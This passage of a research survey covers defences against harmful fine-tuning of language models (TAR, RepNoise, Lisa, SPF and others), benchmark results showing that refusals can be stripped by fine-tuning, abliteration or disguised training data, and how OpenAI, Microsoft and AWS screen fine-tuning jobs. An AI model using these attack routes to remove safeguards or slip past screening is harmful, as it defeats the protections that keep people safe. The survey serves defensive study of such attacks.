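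| Test | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | First TAR release | Second TAR release |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

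The model had almost lost the ability to solve school mathematics problems, mainly because its answers were often nonsense. The MMLU score reflected little of this damage, probably because a multiple-choice test doesn't require coherent writing. TAR had also weakened the model's refusals. The second release complied with more than four times as many HEx-PHI requests (from the 2023 study by Qi, Zeng and colleagues) as the original model did. A developer who used TAR to protect biosecurity would therefore have released a model that was less safe in other ways.

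The second release was also worse than the first at answering harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues asked both models 100 simple questions such as "What is microbiology?" and measured the perplexity of the answers, which is how poorly GPT-2, an older language model, predicts the text. Fluent text scores low. The original Llama scored 3.8, the first TAR release 5.0 and the second 16.4. Cleaning the training data had fixed one weakness, but the new model often produced gibberish when asked about biology of any kind.

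### Which claims survived

RepNoise's central claim failed. Rosati and colleagues reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but repeating their own attack a few times broke the defence. Their narrower observation, that it can work under particular conditions, still holds.

TAR's first claim also failed. Tamirisa and colleagues originally said that the defence could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues defeated it with attacks of 1,000 steps. In the paper's final version, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" and give an attacker's budget of 500 as an example. They corrected the software fault that had made their earlier tests too easy, then averaged each new result over three seeds. Qi and colleagues did not directly test this smaller claim, because their attacks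 on TAR were all longer than 500 steps. They also left out the version of TAR that protects refusals, which had shown only a marginal benefit.

### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues examined two defences closely by hand. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for a successful attack in order to test many models. It covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence, including TAR and circuit breaking, and were tested using the weights published by the defences' designers.

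Each model faced nine attacks. Two imitated well-meant fine-tuning on harmless data, and six trained the model on harmful data in different ways. The ninth disturbed the model's internal activations without changing its weights. For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 sets of training settings to find the one with the highest StrongREJECT score (on a scale from 0 to 1).

A result counted only if the attacked model lost no more than 10% of its previous score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, the search could find models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to be much help. When the program maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for general ability because when tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, its scores on four other tests, covering instructions,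 conversation, mathematics and programming, also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

For all 21 models, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90, though one of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, already scored 0.64 before any tampering, so its safeguards were weak to begin with. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, but a basic method would have worked almost as well. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning on harmful data and 0.81 for LoRA.

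Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores. One defence, CRL, which extends circuit breaking, gave some protection. The model defended with CRL averaged 0.26 after the two types of harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After deliberate attacks, both models averaged 0.85. A developer might reasonably use CRL to keep honest users from weakening the safeguards by accident, but it wouldn't stop anyone who wanted to remove them.

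Among the defended models, TAR did best against the strongest attacks, lowering the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from not answering in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

The improvement of 0.12 may overstate the protection. StrongREJECT gives lower marks for vague or unconvincing help, so a less capable model can score lower without refusing more often. The 10% limit doesn't correct for this, because it compares each model's score after the attack with its own score before. An attack on the TAR model therefore had to preserve an MMLU-Pro score of only about 0.16.

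Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves, using the default settings from the original papers, and applied each to three models. With Booster and three others, the average harmfulness score after deliberate attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine (a later variant of Vaccine) and CTRL reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, but the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

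Qwen's ordinary training lowered the average for its 4-billion-parameter model from 0.84 to 0.76, a larger drop than TAR achieved on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the Llama family, ordinary training made the results slightly more harmful because the models gave better answers. Differences of this size are therefore weak evidence that a special defence has worked.

Hossain and colleagues tested only whether models still refuse harmful requests, so their results don't show whether TAR or data filtering can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. They also did little testing of large models. In preliminary tests, harmful LoRA fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, both above the results for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. These results give no reason to expect that making models larger will solve the problem.

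### A weaker attacker

Booster is designed to defend against a customer who hides a few harmful examples in an upload, not someone with full control of the weights. Hossain and colleagues therefore made a weaker version of the harmful LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples in the data.

They first searched for the strongest version of this weak attack on each undefended model. They then tuned Booster and a version of TAR to withstand it, and searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the defended models. The second search matters because a defence tuned against one fixed attack may fail if the attacker changes a setting.

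The tuned defences helped unevenly against the weak attack. Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the strong attack, every combination of defence and model scored at least 0.82, whether or not the defence was tuned.

Tuning the defences' settings also reduced the damage they did to the models in five of six cases. For example, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.14 with its default settings and by 0.08 with tuned ones. Some of the poor results for published defences may therefore come from settings that didn't suit the model. But tuning the settings did not produce a defence that could withstand a determined attacker.

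### Attacks without training

TAR and SEAM are built to resist fine-tuning, but known attacks that involve no training can also work on protected models. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that such attacks could raise the success rate from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar weaknesses in three other open-weight models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard. It recommends that developers test prompts, internal activations and weights before release.

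The defences have this gap because the model can already do many of the harmful things it refuses to do, so an attacker who gets past the refusals doesn't need to fine-tune it. Protection against fine-tuning is still useful when an attacker wants to teach the model something new, but the model can already do much of what these benchmarks measure.

Kuo and colleagues propose a remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Abliteration is a way of suppressing refusals by editing a model directly. Like TAR, ART simulates an attack at each step of the defensive training, but the simulated attack is abliteration instead of fine-tuning. The developer minimises

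$$-\gamma_{\text{ar}}\log \text{CE}(\tilde\theta;y^-)+\gamma_{\text{ret}}\,\text{CE}(\theta;y^+)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\tilde\theta$ for the weights after the simulated attack. $\text{CE}$ is the ordinary next-token loss. The first term makes harmful answers $y^-$ improbable even after the attack, and the second keeps acceptable answers $y^+$ probable in the model that the developer will release. The two $\gamma$s set the weight of each term. As in TAR, the developer calculates the first correction on the attacked copy and applies it to the original weights.

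On Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. It also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. When Kuo and colleagues added ART to SEAM, abliteration's success rate fell from 80% to 64%. When they added it to TAR, the rate fell from 76% to 55%.

They then tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against both fine-tuning and abliteration. These are the attack success rates:

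| Safeguard | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART gave no protection against fine-tuning, and SEAM gave very little against either attack. TAR with ART was the best combination overall, but the defended model still complied with 43% of harmful requests after one attack and 67% after the other. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that no defence they tested gave full protection, and they describe ART as a first attempt.

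SEAM's poor result here may not contradict its designers' claim that successful harmful training ruins the model. The designers counted an attack as successful only if the model kept some general ability, and this table doesn't apply that condition. Kuo and colleagues also trained SEAM on different data than its designers used. Their results for TAR vary a good deal too. In their main experiment, which used the same benchmark but a different set-up, abliteration succeeded on only 26% of requests to a TAR version of the same Llama model. The ranking of the defences in the table could therefore change with another round of training.

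### How much is a bounded guarantee worth?

According to the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When outside researchers test the defences, the best ones hold for only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to seriously damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

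Part of this gap comes from comparing steps with examples. A training step usually processes a batch of examples, so with batches of 32, ten thousand examples take only about 313 steps. But TAR's original claim was itself counted in steps, and its designers reduced the figure from 5,000 to 500 after outsiders tested it.

One argument for this research is that a safeguard can be useful without stopping every attack, provided that its designers state its limits. Qi and colleagues agree, and compare a claim with stated limits to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe can withstand an expert using a specified set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer can decide whether that is enough.

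A rating like this would be much better than a general claim that a model is "tamper-resistant". For a language model, it would have to specify which kinds of tampering were tested, how much data and computing power the attacker had, and how many attempts they could make. It would also have to include the worst and average results, and the damage the defence did to the model's ordinary abilities. By these standards, TAR's revised claim is incomplete. It sets a maximum length for each attack but no maximum number of attempts, and the defence is still unreliable against some training methods within that length.

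Delaying an attacker protects downloaded weights less than it protects a safe. A safe that resists a burglar for fifteen minutes can give the police time to respond to an alarm, but nobody is watching an attacker who trains a model on their own computer. The attacker can also make as many copies of the model as they like, and once one person has removed the safeguards, they can publish the result for everyone else. The review reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

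Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that people will eventually find ways round tamper resistance, and that a developer can't recall a model after releasing it. They argue that tamper resistance still increases the resources an attacker initially needs, and that it should supplement other measures. Qi and colleagues accept that these defences may increase the resources needed in some cases, but point out that they can do so without improving worst-case security.

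So far, these defences seem to add little time or expense for attackers. At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models, 500 steps of fine-tuning would take roughly 51 minutes. The review estimates that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and leaves open whether a shortage of suitable training data would be a greater obstacle. TAR, meanwhile, leaves the developer with a model that can hardly do school mathematics, a loss that would outweigh even a tenfold increase in the attacker's computing bill.

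The defenders' other reply is that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. When Tamirisa and colleagues added one missed type of attack to TAR's training, the average biosecurity accuracy across all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. This is good evidence that the method can improve and that simulating a wider variety of attacks would be worthwhile. Patching helps only before release, though, because copies that people have already downloaded keep the old weakness, and attackers can choose to use them instead of a better version.

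A defence that works only within certain limits is more useful when someone can enforce those limits. A company with a fine-tuning API decides how many steps to run and can refuse repeated attempts by the same customer, so a defence that holds for 64 steps could be useful to it. But the company can't directly limit harmful examples to 2% of a customer's data. It has to find those examples or change the training so that they do less damage.

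## Does adding safety examples during fine-tuning preserve restraint?

In safety-data mixing, a company with a fine-tuning API adds its own examples of safe behaviour, such as a harmful request followed by a refusal, to the customer's data and trains the model on both. The added examples make the training loss rise if the model stops refusing, which wouldn't happen with the customer's data alone. Mixing can't protect an open-weight model, because an attacker can leave the safety examples out.

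### A few hundred refusals

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested the simplest version of this approach in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They trained three models, two from Meta's first LLaMA family and one called Falcon, on 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful question from a public Anthropic dataset with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, usually a refusal. Adding a few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer and hardly affected their scores on standard tests. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds.

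Bianchi and colleagues started from pretrained models with no safety training. Their experiment shows that a model can learn restraint while learning to follow instructions, but a fine-tuning service has to preserve restraint the model already has.

A provider also has to decide how many safety examples to add to each job. If it adds $m$ of them to a customer's $N$ examples, the training loss is proportional to

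$$L_{\text{customer}}(\theta)+\frac{m}{N}\,L_{\text{safety}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and each $L$ is the average loss on one set of examples. If the provider adds the same stock of safety examples to every job, safety counts for less as the customer's dataset grows.

Suppose an invented model has a single weight. Its refusals work best when the weight is 0, and the customer's task works best when it is 1. Each customer example adds $(1-\theta)^2$ to the total loss, and each safety example adds $90\theta^2$. With 100 safety examples, the total is lowest at

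$$\theta=\frac{N}{N+9{,}000}$$

When the provider adds the same 100 refusals to every job, the weight ends at 0.1, close to the safe value, for a customer with 1,000 examples, but at 0.5 for one with 9,000 and 0.9 for one with 81,000. To bring the weight back to 0.1 for the largest customer, the provider would need 8,100 safety examples, or one for every ten of the customer's. Adding a fixed share of safety examples instead of a fixed number prevents this dilution, but it makes every large job slower and more expensive.

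### Lisa

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) fixes the ratio of safety training to customer training. The provider alternates between a set number of steps on safety data and a set number on the customer's data, so safety data gets the same share of the training however much data the customer uploads.

Alternating between customer data and safety data did little by itself to reduce unsafe answers. Huang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B with customer data that was 10% harmful. The model answered 51.6% of harmful requests unsafely when no training steps used safety data, 48.4% when 100 of every 1,000 did, and 46% when half did. Training on safety data alone gave 34%, so devoting half the steps to safety achieved only about a third of that reduction.

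They suspected that the model was drifting too far in each phase, towards weights that suited only the data it was training on at the time. Lisa therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the weights at the end of the previous phase:

$$\tilde w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\; f(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2$$

$$w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\; h(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w-\tilde w_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the loss on the safety data and $h$ is the loss on the customer's data. The first line is the safety phase, which takes the weights from $w_t$ to $\tilde w_{t+1}$. The second line is the customer phase, which starts from $\tilde w_{t+1}$. The number $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty.

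In the one-weight example, let $f=90w^2$ and $h=(1-w)^2$. Without a penalty, and with each phase run to completion, the weight would swing between 0 and 1. A model released after a customer phase would be at 1, so the safety phases would have had no effect on it. With $\rho=18$, the weight eventually swings between about 0.01 after each safety phase and about 0.11 after each customer phase.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the penalty reduced unsafe answers by up to 6.5 percentage points compared with alternation alone, and lowered accuracy on the customer's task by at most 0.43 points. They also prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough $\rho$, training converges to a point where the pulls of the safety data and the customer's data cancel out. The proof does not establish that the resulting model will refuse harmful requests.

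Later tests suggest that both kinds of mixing wear off as training goes on. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for up to 20 passes over the customer's data. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 1.5%. These are the rates afterwards:

| Customer's data | Passes | Ordinary fine-tuning | Simple mixing | Lisa |
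|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 5 | 95.5% | 25.4% | 12.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 20 | 100% | 64.7% | 55.8% |
| Harmless database queries | 5 | 28.5% | 20.0% | 14.8% |
| Harmless database queries | 20 | 45.0% | 38.5% | 32.4% |

Lisa did better than simple mixing throughout, but a model trained for long enough on harmless database queries still complied with almost a third of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues also found that the best balance between safety and performance on the customer's task depended on the task. A setting that suited programming could leave a model trained on mathematics either unsafe or overcautious.

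### Choosing the safety examples

A provider can write its safety examples in the customer's format. Suppose a customer trains a model to sort messages into categories and answer with one word. If every refusal in the training mix is a paragraph replying to a chat question, the model could learn to refuse in conversation but comply with anything presented as a sorting task. Including refusals in the sorting format would make it harder for the model to learn that distinction.

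The provider also needs a source of good examples. Developers rarely publish their safety-training data, even when they publish the weights, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually can't reuse it. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) have the model generate a substitute. They prompt it to write safety-related requests and then answer them. After removing duplicates and off-topic requests, they use another model to find unsafe answers, and replace these with safe ones. These examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

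The experiments covered four models and five harmless tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning with no safety data added, or with 10% safety data from one of three sources. BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets.

| Model | Nothing added | BeaverTails | Aegis | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 0.95 | 14.01 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
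| Llama 3 | 6.28 | 31.60 | 3.62 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41 | 42.21 | 11.78 | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 45.54 | 43.42 | 12.81 | 13.68 |

Adding BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe than adding nothing, which Fang and colleagues attribute to low-quality and noisy examples. A provider that picked a safety dataset by its name could easily make its model less safe. Of the four developers, only OLMo2's released the original safety data, and mixing that in gave 0.60%, about the same as GR-SAP.

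For Llama 3, nearly all the benefit came from the corrected answers. Replaying the model's own answers without filtering or correction gave 5.91%, hardly better than adding nothing. Dropping the unsafe answers gave 4.99%, and correcting them gave 0.58%. GR-SAP therefore seems to have worked on Llama mainly by training it to refuse requests it had previously answered, and much less by reinforcing its existing behavior.

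More safety data was not always better. In one safety test after training on school mathematics, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 0.86% of requests when the mix contained 10% safety data, and to 8.07% when it contained 30%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the additional data introduces noise. Another possible reason is that the corrected answers ran out. They made up less than a tenth of the generated data, so the larger mix may have relied more on uncorrected examples, which did little to keep Llama safe.

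GR-SAP usually changed accuracy on the customer's task by less than a point. Mistral's accuracy, however, fell by about nine points on a test of pronouns and four on medical questions. All these results come from customers with harmless data, so they provide little evidence about attackers.

### Limiting how far the model moves

A provider can also restrict how much fine-tuning changes the model. Qi and colleagues did this by keeping the first five tokens of each answer close to the original model's behaviour. The restriction applies to every customer, whether or not their data is harmful.

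Adaptive regularisation, which Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, developed, tightens the restriction when the training data looks dangerous. At each training step $t$, the loss is

$$(1-\beta_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}}+\beta_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}},\qquad \beta_t=0.1+0.8\,s_t$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's examples, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. The risk score $s_t$ runs from 0 for a batch of examples that looks safe to 1 for one that looks harmful. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}}$ gets 90% of the weight when the score is 0, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ gets 90% when it is 1.

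Goel and colleagues tried two ways to calculate the score. The first uses a simple classifier to read the original model's internal activations before that model starts to answer, which adds almost no training time. The second uses a separate language model to judge the answers, which adds about 18% to training time.

They fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes and measured these attack success rates:

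| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lisa | Restricted opening tokens | Adaptive regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 65.1% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 69.0% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 67.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 63.2% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 68.2% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

Both restrictions worked far better than Lisa. The training examples and the test requests came from the same benchmark, HEx-PHI, but the protection carried over to other benchmarks. On HarmBench, adaptive regularisation cut the average share of harmful answers from 85.3% to 9.5%.

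The adaptive part contributed little in this test, though. When Goel and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.9 throughout training, the attack success rate was 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, almost the same as with the adaptive version. That makes sense, because there is no reason to loosen the restriction when all the data is harmful. Adapting it should help more when a customer's data is mostly harmless.

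Zhang and colleagues restrict the direction in which the model moves. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), needs just one safety example, a generic request to get around safety checks followed by a refusal. At each step it calculates how the weights should change to preserve that refusal and how they should change to fit the customer's data. If the two conflict, SPF removes the conflicting part of the customer's change:

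$$G=G^u-U_kU_k^{\top}G^u$$

$G^u$ is the gradient matrix of the customer's loss, and $U_k$ contains the $k$ main directions of the gradient for the safety example. About ten directions were enough, and most of what the model learned for the customer's task lay outside them.

When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful examples, the attack success rate was 0% with SPF, 12.6% with Lisa, 29.4% with simple mixing and 97.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy in mathematics was 84.7% with SPF and 84.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, but lower with the two mixing methods, at 83.2% for Lisa and 82.7% for simple mixing.

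Some of SPF's other results are surprisingly good. Mistral complied with 23.6% of harmful requests before fine-tuning but only 1.8% after SPF training on mathematics. Removing harmful changes should preserve a model's restraint, but it is less obvious why training on mathematics would greatly increase it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the customer's examples happen to push the model towards refusing, and SPF keeps those changes. That may be right, but other researchers should repeat the experiment before a provider relies on the result.

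### More harmful data, and better disguised

Goel and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into Alpaca's harmless instructions, at shares from 1% to 9%. With ordinary fine-tuning, a 1% share raised the attack success rate to 70–93%, depending on the model, and larger shares made little further difference. Across all the shares, the rate was 1–9% with adaptive regularisation and 3–12% with restricted opening tokens.

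Neither restriction made the models' answers to everyday instructions much worse. Goel and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare those answers with reference answers. The models' answers were rated better 59% to 80% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 54% to 77% with restricted opening tokens and 53% to 79% with adaptive regularisation.

Adaptive regularisation did worse when the data didn't look harmful. After fine-tuning on school mathematics with this method, Phi-3.5-mini complied with 19% of harmful requests, compared with 29% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.4% beforehand. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.1% to 11.7%, though Llama-3.1-8B reached only 2.7%. A likely reason is that the mathematics problems got low risk scores, so the restriction was weakest. The method also gave limited protection against an attack that trains a model to be generally obedient. After that attack, Qwen2.5-7B complied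 with 16% of harmful requests, compared with 22.8% without the defence.

Goel and colleagues took that attack, and another that hides harmful behaviour behind a secret phrase, from earlier research rather than designing training data to defeat their own method. Zhang and colleagues describe some of their tests as adaptive, but in these the attacker used prompts to trick the finished model and did not tailor the fine-tuning data to SPF. The low percentages are therefore weaker evidence of worst-case security than they appear. TAR and RepNoise also looked much stronger before other researchers tried to break them.

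An attacker who uses an API has fewer options than one who has the weights. They can't remove the safety examples, switch off the penalty or run extra training steps, but they can choose what to upload. Adaptive regularisation shares a weakness with upload screening because both depend on recognising harmful data. Examples that the scoring system rates as safe get the loosest restriction.

### When every example is acceptable

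Customers can also cause harm with data that would pass any reasonable check. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on sets of about 1,000 questions and answers. Every answer was appropriate in its own setting. For example, one set advised researchers to keep their data and share it with colleagues. Bakman and colleagues then asked the model about situations in which the same advice would be wrong, such as what an app developer should do with users' personal information. The table shows the range across the four models for the share of answers that a language model judged to be clearly inappropriate:

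| Subject of the training data | Subject of the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting animals by sex for breeding | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | Advice on physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

They call this context confusion. A provider could easily miss it, because the models' results on three broader tests of behaviour hardly changed.

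Bakman and colleagues tried to prevent the privacy failure by adding between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples from a public dataset. They also tried the safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues had published. Neither reliably reduced the inappropriate answers. With 4,000 safety examples and 1,000 from the customer, safety data made up 80% of the total, so dilution can't explain the result. But adding 50 good answers to questions about users' privacy returned the rate of inappropriate answers to its level before fine-tuning.

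This seems to happen because the model's internal activations for the two kinds of question are very similar, so training on one also changes how it treats the other. When Bakman and colleagues made the activations less similar during training, inappropriate answers became much rarer in most cases. They wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, so their results probably exaggerate how often this would happen by accident. But rewording the questions reduced the effect without eliminating it, and a milder version also appeared with 391 examples selected from Dolly, an existing public dataset.

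This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a single generic refusal can protect against many kinds of harm, including malware, fraud and violations of privacy, because they tested only requests that a model should refuse. An app developer who asks how to handle customer records has made a reasonable request and needs good advice, and thousands of refusals teach a model little about what that advice should be.

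Safety-data mixing should therefore work best for harms that the safety examples cover or that call for a similar refusal. Assuming that it protects against other harms would be risky. Persuasion could easily be one of those other harms, since GPT-4o refused to help with harmful acts directly but often tried to persuade someone else to commit them. Adding more refusals of direct requests might not change that.

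The rise in arguments for conspiracy theories after Chang and colleagues' training on harmless persuasion looks a little like context confusion. Bakman and colleagues did not test persuasion, so it is unclear whether 50 well-chosen examples would correct the problem as they did for privacy. The provider would also have to anticipate the problem before running the customer's job, which Bakman and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty with their remedy.

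## How do companies screen fine-tuning jobs, and what gets past them?

A company that sells fine-tuning can turn customers away, reject their data or withhold the finished model, so it doesn't have to make its training procedure safe for every dataset. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all offered fine-tuning of their own models. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) lists the checks in current use as filters on the uploaded data, tests of the finished model, and moderation of its answers once people start using it. Providers also decide who may start a job and can suspend accounts afterwards.

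### Who may train which model

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its list of planned retirements. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from all remaining customers. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying models. It is due to retire GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Qi, Zeng and colleagues attacked in 2023, on October 23, 2026.

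OpenAI gave no reason in the notice. Closing the service will stop attackers from using it, but until then the rules sort customers by how recently they used it, which is weak evidence of their intentions.

The table shows which models three services offered for fine-tuning in 2026. Its sources are OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* and Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

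| Service | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, supervised fine-tuning | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | None |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 in three sizes, o4-mini; GPT-5 in private preview | Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b |
| Amazon Bedrock, reinforcement fine-tuning | Nova 2 Lite | gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B |

Supervised fine-tuning is the ordinary kind, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader. The model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from the grader's scores.

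Most of the closed models in the table are well behind the best ones. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI now recommends its GPT-5.6 models to customers whose older models it is retiring. Someone who got past all of OpenAI's checks would therefore have a less capable model than the company's newer ones. Older models remain useful to attackers, though. Kowal and colleagues removed GPT-4o's restraint about persuasion through OpenAI's API. Microsoft announced that it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o from April 2026, and gave new customers until March 31 to sign up.

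Both cloud companies have also added open-weight models to their fine-tuning services. Amazon did so in February 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026), and Microsoft says its additions let customers train such models without managing the hardware. Screening protects less here because a customer who fails the checks can download the same model and train it elsewhere, though the provider can still avoid hosting the result.

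### From upload to suspension

Microsoft describes its checks in the most detail. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* (2025), before training, Microsoft checks each dataset for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the new model and measures how often its answers are harmful in the same four categories. A model that exceeds the acceptable rate never becomes available. Customers can't change these thresholds, and they don't pay for a job that fails either check.

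Customers who pause the training of an OpenAI model on Microsoft's service can use the partly trained version only after Microsoft has run its safety evaluation on it, so they can't avoid the evaluation by stopping early. Microsoft describes these checks only for OpenAI models, so it's unclear whether Llama or Qwen models go through them too.

After fine-tuning, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, threats, propaganda and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. OpenAI's guide doesn't include the thresholds, the number of test questions or any mention of a check on uploaded data. Customers seem to have run into such a check, though. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, they complain that the company rejected their files as unsafe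 without explaining what was wrong.

Amazon discloses less about its tests. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions automated tests of a fine-tuned model's responses but doesn't give their categories or thresholds. It warns that customers may have to pay for a job that fails the tests. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* also lists an error message for jobs whose materials may conflict with Anthropic's terms, which suggests that Amazon screens at least some training data.

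AWS discloses more about how it monitors fine-tuned models once they are in use. It may run classifiers on customers' prompts and the models' answers, and it looks for repeated violations. If it finds any, it can ask the customer for an explanation and suspend their access. In June 2026 it described this monitoring as fully automated, with no person reading the prompts or answers.

Amazon's rules for keeping customers' exchanges with models now differ between models, at least in some places. As of October 2026, the European cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lets Amazon keep everything customers send to or receive from Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and lets staff review suspicious exchanges. For OpenAI's closed models, Amazon keeps only the exchanges that a classifier has flagged. The open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt from that rule, though customers can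 fine-tune one of them, gpt-oss-20B. This edition doesn't mention fine-tuned models, but that is weak evidence about Amazon's practice elsewhere.

OpenAI, for its part, refers developers in OpenAI's *Safety best practices* to the safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring that it applies itself.

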